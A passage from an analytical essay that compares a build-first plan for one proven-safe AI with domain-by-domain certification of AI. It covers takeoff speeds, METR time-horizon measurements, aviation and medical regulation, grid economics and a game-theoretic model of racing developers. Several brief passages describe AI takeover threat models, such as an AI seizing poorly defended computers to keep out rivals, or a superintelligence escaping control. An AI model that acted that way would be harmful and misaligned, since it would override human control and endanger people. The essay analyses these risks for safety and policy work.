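| Arrival date | Late enough to finish the proof | Late enough to have tools and laws ready |
| Takeoff | Short enough for the leader to win outright | Long enough for several rounds of certification |
| Lead | Longer than the safety work and the time needed to stop rivals | Nobody far enough ahead to ignore the rules |

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

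In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would keep improving one another. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most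 tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually build up across a large community.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not improve the most important part of the process, the brains the team used to think. An AI that improves its own thinking also gets better at making the next improvement. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, but grows exponentially if the average is slightly more than one. A small improvement in an AI's design could make a similar difference.

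Hanson also listed what affects how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap is larger when competitors have very different resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they buy from one another. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

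Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list. He added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and the possibility that an AI takes over poorly defended computers and then keeps rivals out. So the two men mostly disagreed about which items would matter most for AI.

### Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over as the main defender of gradual progress.

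In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the economy and give its owner enormous military power. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing very fast and had other AIs nearly as capable.

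Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even this slow takeoff would require the world economy to grow by about 19% a year for four years, compared with about 3% a year now.

One argument for a fast takeoff is that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans built a civilisation, so a small change might also make AI much more capable. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a minor change in what it selected for could produce a big jump. AI developers are constantly trying to make their systems more useful, so one team is less likely to find an easy gain of that size that the others have missed.

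When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the argument in 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that the slightly worse version had to be nearly as useful. For example, a nuclear pile just below the critical size produces very little. He also expected regulation to keep early AI from transforming much of the economy. An AI could design cheap houses without changing the planning rules that stop people from building them. If Yudkowsky is right, economic growth could look ordinary until just before a superintelligence arrives, and a government that waits for an economic upheaval before restricting unverified AI will wait too long.

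### Measurements of AI progress in late 2026

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster growth would slow that year or the next, but there was no sign of this by November.

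ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long humans take on each task changes the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that a tenfold increase in task length is much easier for AI from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

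It is less clear how far these gains extend to work that a computer can't check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

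*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates of AI time horizons with figures for real work inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over any 27-hour job to AI.

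### Forecasts of arrival and takeoff

AI can do much of the work of AI research before it can do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much this already speeds up progress. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

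The report persuaded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

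These forecasts mainly concern when advanced AI will arrive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. I. J. Good predicted that AI would improve itself. Without more computing power, this self-improvement can keep accelerating only if each gain in capability speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The speed-up at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments cancels the benefit of extra researchers, but Davidson thinks the shortage could still become serious later.

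Suppose AI doubles in capability in four months. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 20 months. If each takes 20% longer, the tenth doubling alone would take nearly 21 months. The first two or three doublings wouldn't show clearly whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, especially with measurements as uncertain as METR's.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by naive extrapolation, that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Project's own record shows how unsteady such estimates are. Its *AI 2027* scenario had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's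 pace. If that continued, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

The build-first plan would fail if advanced AI arrived in 2027 and nothing else changed, because nobody has yet written down the full theorem that would have to be proved about a sovereign AI. Automated researchers might help to write it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sets a target of March 2028 for an AI that can do research under human supervision, and expects it to work on alignment too. But if humans can't tell whether that AI's theory of a good sovereign is right, they will be relying on the judgement of an AI that nobody has proved safe.

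### How far ahead the leader is

In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If time horizons double every four months, that is a lead of about five weeks. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the front, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were only some months behind.

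Public models don't settle the question, because a company may have a much better one that it hasn't released. Naam considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead in automating its research, but Anthropic has published too little for outsiders to tell. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's assessment were meant to remove information that could help other developers. This supports Hanson's point about leaks, because if one document could help competitors catch up, the lead depends partly on secrecy. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

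A small lead could still become decisive if progress got much faster. At the current doubling time, a project two months ahead has an AI that can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, the same lead would let it handle tasks about 20 times as long. Yudkowsky's first-mover effect could therefore occur even if no project is far ahead now, but only if progress keeps accelerating until a lead of weeks is enough to stop everyone else, and the rival can't steal or copy the advantage in the meantime.

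### Twelve months to certify a system

Suppose certifying a system takes twelve months, from agreeing on the specification to switching the system on. At 3.6 months per doubling, the length of tasks AI can handle would double about 3.3 times in that period, a roughly tenfold increase. If the best public model can handle 27-hour tasks when the work starts, new models when the work ends will handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

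| Time to certify | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | about 100 times | 11 times |

This growth doesn't by itself make a certificate wrong. A grid obeys the same physics however capable AI becomes, and a correctly verified firewall blocks the attacks its specification covers, whoever devises them. But assumptions about people and other machines can become false as AI improves. A world model may assume that attackers can't coordinate ten thousand electric car chargers, which may be reasonable at first but false within a year. Certified AI also falls behind, because a controller built on last year's model has to compete with products built on this year's.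 ARIA stopped its machine-learning strand largely because frontier models had improved faster than it expected.

Better AI can shorten the cycle too. Suppose eight of the twelve months go on writing the proof and four on measurements, public consultation and a field trial. If AI reduces the proof to a few days, the cycle takes a little over four months, and task length grows by a factor of about 2.2 over the cycle instead of 10. Any further reduction has to come from the other four months, and some of that work can't go much faster because, for example, a trial of how a controller handles winter demand has to include a winter.

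### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this kind of delay applies to AI generally. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to find ways to speed up such trials rather than treat them as a fixed limit. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because in their tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

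*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and their way of working.

If this is right, the domain-by-domain plan has much more time than the doubling rate suggests. Hospitals and grid companies would adopt any powerful AI slowly, so certified systems could be ready before they chose which AI to use. The build-first plan would look worse, because even a very intelligent AI would have to work through slow institutions, or find a way around them, to control anything.

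However, slow adoption protects against economic disruption better than it protects against an AI that escapes or is used as a weapon. A hospital that delays buying AI can still be hit by an AI cyberattack. Slow adoption elsewhere also doesn't slow research inside an AI company, which can start using a new model to develop its successor the day the model is ready. Takeoff could therefore be slow by Christiano's economic definition even if AI goes from human ability to superintelligence in a year. The domain-by-domain plan needs both the economy and AI itself to change slowly, because certified systems need time to spread through the economy and governments need time to restrict unverified AI before it becomes too capable to control.

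### When neither plan has enough time

Building one proven-safe AI first requires a takeoff fast enough for the leader to win, while certifying AI domain by domain requires one slow enough for certification to keep up. A takeoff can be too slow for the first plan and still too fast for the second.

Suppose that three developers launch their AIs within two months of one another, that an AI needs six months after launch to become powerful enough to stop its rivals, and that certifying a system takes a year. When the last developer launches, the leader's AI still needs at least four months. If certification starts when the leader launches, the first systems are only halfway through it when the leader's AI becomes powerful enough. Even if that AI is perfectly safe, it can't stop the others in time, and no certified system is in place to limit the damage.

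With these figures, the build-first plan needs an AI that can stop its rivals in less than two months, even if the safety work takes no time. The domain-by-domain plan needs a takeoff of at least three years if it requires at least three rounds of certification. Both plans fail if the takeoff falls between these limits. The *AI 2027* takeoff of about a year and the slower version that Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February are both in this range. Faster certification would lower the upper limit. If each round took four months, three rounds would fit into a year.

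A larger lead would narrow the gap, for instance if several developers merged their projects. Developers who are nearly tied also have a reason to agree to slow down, because none of them can count on winning. They are few enough to negotiate practically, although a secret breakthrough or a project outside the agreement could undo it.

Lifland and colleagues recommend a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. A pause delays arrival, but it lengthens takeoff only if developers also move slowly after it ends. If they stop for a year and then resume at full speed, the engineers certifying grid controllers could finish their first round, but they would have to do the second during the same six-month takeoff. The domain-by-domain plan would gain more from a limit on the rate of progress, such as a rule that no developer may train a much more capable model until regulators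 have reviewed the last one. The build-first team could use the extra time under either policy, but an extra year helps it only if the proof is about a year away.

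## Whether regulated markets give verified AI a foothold

Even if engineers can certify AI quickly enough, somebody has to buy it. Dalrymple expected the first customers to come from industries where mistakes are expensive. His commercial case for the domain-by-domain plan has four premises:

1. In safety-critical industries, companies avoid AI because they can't rely on it.
2. A proof would give them enough reason to trust it.
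3. Regulators would accept the proof as evidence.
4. Success in these industries would set the standard for AI in general.

If the first three are true, companies will pay for verified AI even where the law allows unverified AI. Those sales will reduce the danger from AI elsewhere only if the fourth is also true.

### Whether distrust keeps AI out

Some of ARIA's application teams began with the belief that distrust was holding AI back. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. Small changes in when these devices use power could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations. One central computer can't calculate and send instructions for so many devices, so researchers have turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error to work together.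 The Oxford team says grid operators haven't adopted this because it lacks safety guarantees. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, also called reliability a critical barrier when it announced its ARIA project on trial design.

Both teams were explaining why their own projects were needed. Companies in critical industries already use a lot of AI without proofs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised well over a thousand medical devices that use AI, mostly for reading medical images, without requiring formal proofs about their neural networks. SustainabilityHQ's *AI-Powered Energy Savings*, a vendor's case study, reports that the Philippine mobile operator Globe used AI-driven software to cut the energy use of its national radio network by up to 5.5% in seven months. In Britain, National Grid and Emerald AI (2025) announced a live trial of software that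 adjusts a data centre's power use to suit the grid. Industrial News' *AI usage moves from pilot to pillar, claims LogiPharma in new report* describes a survey of 100 senior supply-chain leaders. The organisers concluded from it that AI had moved from pilots to practical deployment.

These companies have other ways to limit the damage from a mistake. A radiologist also looks at the scan. If software turns off a mobile transmitter at the wrong moment, some customers get a poor signal until the transmitter comes back on. Researchers are building similar protections into AI agents for electricity grids. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) gives its full mark for safety to Grid-Agent, which checks a planned correction before making it and can undo it afterwards.

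Distrust is a stronger barrier where people can't check each decision and can't easily reverse a bad one, as with coordinating home devices. Nobody could approve a separate instruction for every car charger in Britain, and if enough of them switched on together, the grid could fail before anyone reacted.

### What supply-chain staff wanted from AI

The most detailed evidence about customers comes from HASH, a startup that builds software for modelling complex organisations. For *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH's researchers held more than 100 interviews in 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies.

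In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, said guarantees are needed because today's frontier models are 95–99% accurate on some problems. That may be fine for a sales tool that gets one name in a hundred wrong, but it isn't good enough for getting medicines to a hospital before supplies run out.

Many of the people HASH interviewed didn't want full automation in the near term. They wanted to see why an AI had made a recommendation, and to approve or change its decisions before they took effect. Current tools rarely support this well. Even when a system made few errors, staff often repeated its analysis by hand because they couldn't trace how it had reached its answer.

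A proof could save some of that work. Suppose a planner needs an hour to decide how to respond to a shortage. An AI produces a plan in a minute, but the planner spends 50 minutes checking it, so the company saves only nine minutes. If a certificate lets the planner spend ten minutes checking only the assumptions, the company saves 49 minutes.

However, a certificate shows only that a plan stays within agreed limits. It doesn't explain why the AI chose one supplier over another, and it doesn't help if the planner knows something missing from the world model. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025), an interim report on HASH's interviews, found that planners often override their existing software for this reason. One knew that a certain market always overestimated demand for a product. Others said that their software allowed an unrealistic amount of time for switching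 a factory between products, or that the Covid pandemic had distorted its forecasts. A proof based on the same data would have the same errors.

HASH found that pilots most consistently struggled to get usable data. Much of the knowledge behind important decisions was only in people's heads, and suppliers were sometimes unable or unwilling to share theirs. Some companies had strict rules on confidential data or were too busy replacing their main computer systems to start another experiment. A proof solves none of these problems, and most of them make it harder to build the world model that a proof needs.

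Pickering had earlier called it a mistake to think that poor data prevents a company from benefiting from AI. Some companies had got quick results with little more than Microsoft Teams and Excel. This is compatible with HASH's later finding, because a general-purpose model can summarise a messy spreadsheet today, while a verified controller needs an accurate model of the whole process it manages. So companies can start using unverified AI sooner than verified AI, even in an industry that strongly needs reliability.

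HASH proposes to close the gap in stages. A company first brings its data together and writes down how it makes decisions. It then adds monitoring and forecasts, followed by recommendations that people approve, and finally lets the AI act by itself. HASH expects every stage to be useful, which makes the work easier to sell. But a company can therefore get many of the benefits and stop before automated action, where a proof matters most.

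### How aviation regulators treat proofs

Aviation regulators already accept proofs about ordinary software. Under DO-178C, the main international standard for software on aircraft, developers classify each program by the worst effect its failure could have. A program whose failure could cause a crash is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. Developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace all the code back to requirements, so that the program does nothing the requirements don't call for.

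A supplement published in 2011, DO-333, lets developers use proofs in place of some tests. They must show that the proof method is sound, justify its assumptions, and still test the program on real hardware. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small units of code with proofs when it developed software for the A380.

Neural networks don't fit this process. Training sets the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and nobody can link each number to a requirement. Testing every line of code doesn't reveal much either, because the network runs the same few lines of arithmetic whether its answer is good or bad.

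The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore developing what it calls learning assurance, which adds checks on the training data, the training process and the network's performance on new data. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study of how formal methods could contribute, using the example of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. A proof can show, for instance, that a small change in the sensor readings never causes a large change in the estimate. This is useful evidence that the estimate is stable, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

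EASA has issued guidance on machine learning since 2021 and published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers may use formal methods for some of the evidence but don't have to. Supervised AI therefore has a way into aviation before the autonomous systems for which a proof would be most valuable.

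The probabilities in Dalrymple's specifications don't fit easily into aviation rules either. For large aircraft, the chance of a failure that would cause a crash must be about one in a billion or less per flight hour, so a sample limit of one in 10,000 is far too weak. DO-178C also doesn't assign software a failure probability. Regulators rely on the discipline of the development process, so they would need a new way to use a certificate that states a probability.

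### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Medical regulators mostly want evidence about patients. In the United States, the maker of an AI device usually has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The evidence may come from tests on stored scans or from a clinical trial. A proof can't establish that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, because nobody has a formal definition of how every tumour looks.

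A proof could do more for an insulin pump, which controls a quantity that scientists can model. In 2008 the FDA accepted a world model as evidence in this field when it let developers of automatic insulin controllers replace animal trials with a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes. They still had to test the controllers on people, which is the most important step.

The FDA also lets manufacturers get approval in advance for certain changes to an AI device. The manufacturer describes the changes and the tests that each new version must pass. A formal proof could be one of those tests. That would suit repeated certification, because a retrained network needs a new proof but wouldn't always need a new FDA application.

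The EU AI Act applies more directly to infrastructure. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must manage risks, keep records, achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act doesn't require a formal proof, and a provider that has one must still make human oversight possible.

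For critical infrastructure, providers also assess their own compliance, so no outside body examines a proof before the product goes on sale. An officially recognised European technical standard that accepted proofs would give them clear legal value, because the law presumes that a company following such a standard meets the requirements it covers. It could build on ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

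The Act's duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. For AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. ARIA's programme will end just as the first of these duties take effect, so it will have almost no chance to test how authorities treat a proof under the Act. The Act also doesn't govern the operation of Britain's grid.

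Ammann recognises in the 2026 thesis that a proof is valuable only if other people, such as regulators, will act on it. Regulators have accepted proofs about ordinary code and a model of diabetes, which suggests they are open to using proofs as evidence. But none of these rules gives a company a standard way to remove human supervision by proving something about a neural network. WBR, which organises the LogiPharma conference, found that regulatory uncertainty and cultural resistance were holding back AI in pharmaceutical supply chains. Clearer rules would therefore help, but they could help supervised, unverified AI just as much.

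### What the application teams have measured

ARIA's application teams have published no measured gain from running a certified AI in place of an existing system. The first phase wasn't designed to produce one. In the 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to study customers' needs, find data and draft models by hand. A second phase would have built products, and the most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of them by 2028. ARIA cancelled that phase, so the commercial case remains mostly untested.

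The Oxford energy project ended in May 2026. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results: a method for coordinating large numbers of home devices without exceeding the local network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by limiting the power their processors use. The summary doesn't compare either result with what grid operators do now.

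In telecommunications, the company Net AI had an energy-saving application before its ARIA project began. VMware reported that the application cut the energy use of a simulated radio network by 50%. Globe reported a saving of up to 5.5% on a real network with a different system. The systems and networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a good reason to wait for field trials. Lindus Health announced its clinical-trials project at the project's start, and the announcement contained no results.

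HASH's report cites large sums from consultancies, but these describe the size of problems or the effects of other technology. For example, it cites an estimate that the pharmaceutical industry loses over $35 billion a year because products get too warm or too cold. HASH proposes an AI that would predict when this will happen to a shipment and reroute it, but has not yet shown how many shipments this would save. Measurements may still come. In May 2026 HASH was working with chemical and biopharmaceutical companies on real applications, and the University of Birmingham lists a project with the drug company AstraZeneca that runs until November 2027.

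Working outside the programme, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) designed a learning controller for local electricity networks and derived probabilistic limits on its safety in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*. The controller performed better than other learning methods, including ones designed for safety, and was "highly competitive" with a conventional optimisation method. This suggests that safety need not reduce performance much. But a grid company that already has the conventional method would need another reason to switch, such as faster decisions or lower costs.

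Such methods may also be hard to extend to a whole grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) points out that many grid decisions are choices between separate options, such as which lines to connect. Just 30 on/off switches have over a billion possible combinations. Methods that rely on small, smooth corrections to a command don't apply directly to these choices.

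### How much the grid is worth

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) illustrates the possible benefits with the cost of balancing Britain's grid, which it puts at £7 billion for 2022/23. It says even small improvements in the energy sector could save huge amounts.

The £7 billion is a total cost, and no controller could save most of it. The grid operator pays power stations and other suppliers to produce more or less electricity, so that supply matches demand and no line carries too much. Part of the cost comes from the price of gas, which was exceptionally high after Russia invaded Ukraine, and part from a shortage of power lines between Scottish wind farms and English cities. Better software can use existing lines and batteries more efficiently, but it can't build new lines. The grid operator's reports also give a lower total for that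 year, about £4 billion, and a much lower one for the next.

Saving 1% of the cost would be worth £70 million a year on ARIA's figure and £40 million on the operator's. Dalrymple wanted applications worth at least hundreds of millions. To save £200 million a year, a controller would have to cut the cost by about 3% on ARIA's figure or 5% on the operator's, which is ambitious but not absurd.

The proof may account for only part of any saving. Suppose a certified controller cuts a £4 billion bill by 5%, or £200 million. If the operator would never use AI without a proof, the whole saving is due to the proof. But if an uncertified AI with human supervision would save 4%, the proof adds only £40 million, before subtracting the cost of building and maintaining the world model. The commercial value of verification therefore depends heavily on how well supervision works.

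### From narrow controllers to general AI

Even if a certified grid controller makes money, the company that buys it may still use unverified general AI to write software, plan maintenance and answer customers, because the controller can't do those jobs. Commercial success also wouldn't show how to certify a general-purpose model, whose specification would be far harder to write than the controller's.

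Past safety standards spread to industries where a failure could kill people and where regulators or large customers insisted on evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronics from the late 1990s, became the basis for standards in cars, railways and chemical plants. Makers of phone apps and websites never adopted anything similar, although many employ engineers who could have done so.

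Supporters of the plan can reply that verification tools spread more easily than standards do, especially if the tools are open source, as ARIA's are meant to be. Ammann's thesis cites seL4, a verified operating-system core that a US military research programme used in several kinds of vehicle. Attackers hired to break into the vehicles' systems, including a helicopter's, failed to defeat the verified components. Verified cryptographic code has spread even further, reaching billions of people through Chrome and Firefox, though no law requires it. Browser developers could adopt it easily because it was free and about as fast as the code it replaced.

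ARIA's change of direction fits this pattern. Its 2024 call excluded verified software because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. Two years later, verified software became the programme's main application. Vilkinsons expects lessons from biopharmaceuticals to transfer to other industries, and HASH has started looking for partners elsewhere in manufacturing and supply chains.

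These examples suggest that methods for verifying components can be applied to AI systems. A verified firewall around a general-purpose AI can block connections the owner hasn't allowed, but it can't show that the AI's advice is sound or that code the AI writes for another computer is harmless.

Ammann has argued that "strategic narrowness" may be the key to safe and transformative AI. On this view, society could get many of the benefits of AI without certifying a general-purpose model. But customers would have to choose the narrow systems even when one general model was cheaper and could do all their tasks. A regulator may require a grid operator to use the certified product, but advertising agencies and software companies usually have no such regulator.

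## Whether certified AI can succeed while unverified AI is unrestrained

Suppose Britain certifies the AI that runs its grid, medicine deliveries and medical devices, and every proof is correct. Meanwhile, a company in another country trains a superintelligence without a safety proof and loses control of it. The certificates would do little to help. A grid certificate limits the harm that one controller can cause, but it doesn't stop a different AI from designing a pathogen. It might not even protect the grid, because the proof assumes limits on what attackers can do, and a superintelligence could exceed them.

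As an invented example, suppose the certified systems together have a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe and the uncertified superintelligence has a 10% chance. Making the certified systems perfect would lower the total risk from about 10.1% to 10%.

So unless hardened infrastructure can make such an AI harmless, the domain-by-domain plan needs other developers not to build one. They can still build other unverified AI, such as a chatbot that writes advertising slogans, if it can't cause a catastrophe. But somebody has to decide which systems are too dangerous and keep every developer from building them until the acute risk period is over.

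### A game with two players

Dalrymple hoped that rivals would hold back by choice, and the 2024 thesis includes a small game to show when they might. Two players, such as two countries, are racing to build advanced AI, and each chooses a strategy without knowing the other's choice. A player who chooses "safe" uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period ends, while one who chooses "mainstream" accepts no such restriction.

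An accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning the race with mainstream AI that causes no accident is worth 1. Dalrymple made these further assumptions:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with a probability of 50%, and safe AI with a probability of 0.6%.
- If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A safe player wins against a mainstream one only 5% of the time.
- A player who loses to mainstream AI gets 0.1 if there is no accident. A player who loses to safe AI gets at least 99% of what the winner gets, because the safe design is supposed to serve everybody.
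- Safe AI earns 16.9% of what mainstream AI would earn for ten years, and the full amount after that.

The players also care less about money that arrives later. Dalrymple discounted it by 5.33% a year, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time. At that rate, the first ten years account for about 40.5% of all future value and the later years for 59.5%. Safe AI is therefore worth 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

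The expected payoffs follow from these numbers:

- If both choose safe, accidents are so rare that each still gets about 0.66.
- If both choose mainstream, each gets either 1 or 0.1 when there is no accident, which averages 0.55. Half the time there is an accident, so the payoff is about 0.28.
- A mainstream player facing a safe one gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 from winning, plus about 0.03 from the rare races it loses. The total is 0.51.
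- A safe player facing a mainstream one gets about 0.03 from winning and 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 from losing, or 0.08 altogether.

| A player's own choice | The other chooses safe | The other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by matching the other's choice. If the other chooses safe, safe yields 0.66 and mainstream 0.51, while if the other chooses mainstream, safe yields only 0.08 and mainstream 0.28. Both matching outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare each alone. Both players prefer mutual safety, but if they start in the mainstream race, neither wants to leave first.

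How confident must a player be before choosing safe? If p is the probability that the other player chooses safe, then safe is better when

0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p).

This holds when p is above about 57%, which is hard to achieve with more players. Suppose a single mainstream rival does as much damage as in the two-player game. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of choosing safe, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five rivals, barely above the threshold, and 35% with ten.

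### How much depends on the numbers

The 50% accident risk isn't a forecast. Dalrymple calls it "minimally confident", because an even split between two outcomes is never very far from the true probability. But the result changes a great deal if the players believe a different number:

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Payoff for mainstream against safe | Confidence needed to choose safe |
|---|---|---|
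| 20% | 0.79 | No confidence is enough |
| 40% | 0.60 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 57% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 23% |
| 95% | 0.08 | None |

When the accident risk falls below about 34%, both players choosing safe is no longer an equilibrium, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by choosing mainstream whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both chose safe. Both choosing mainstream remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds about 93%.

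Prominent estimates of the risk are below the 34% threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said 20% in 2023. These figures don't measure exactly the same thing as an accident in the game. Still, a developer who believed 20% and accepted Dalrymple's other numbers would choose mainstream even if its rival were certain to choose safe. If one developer believes 20% and the other 50%, the first still chooses mainstream, and the second's best response is to do the same.

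This can change if the players are more patient. In a sensitivity test, Dalrymple also tried a discount rate of 1%, which gives more weight to the distant future. At that rate, mutual safety is an equilibrium as long as the accident risk is above about 9%. At an accident risk of 20%, a player would need to be about 75% confident in the other player. But at a discount rate of 10%, closer to what investors expect from a risky company, mutual safety is not an equilibrium even if the accident risk is 50%. A patient government might therefore agree to a restriction that a company under pressure from its shareholders would refuse.

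The length of the restriction matters more than the 17% of value that certified AI retains during it, because most of the value comes after the ten years. If certified AI earned nothing for those ten years, mutual safety would still be an equilibrium, although each player would need to be 70% confident in the other instead of 57%. Players could accept a restriction of up to about 17 years if certified AI retained 17% of the value, and up to about 13 years if it retained none.

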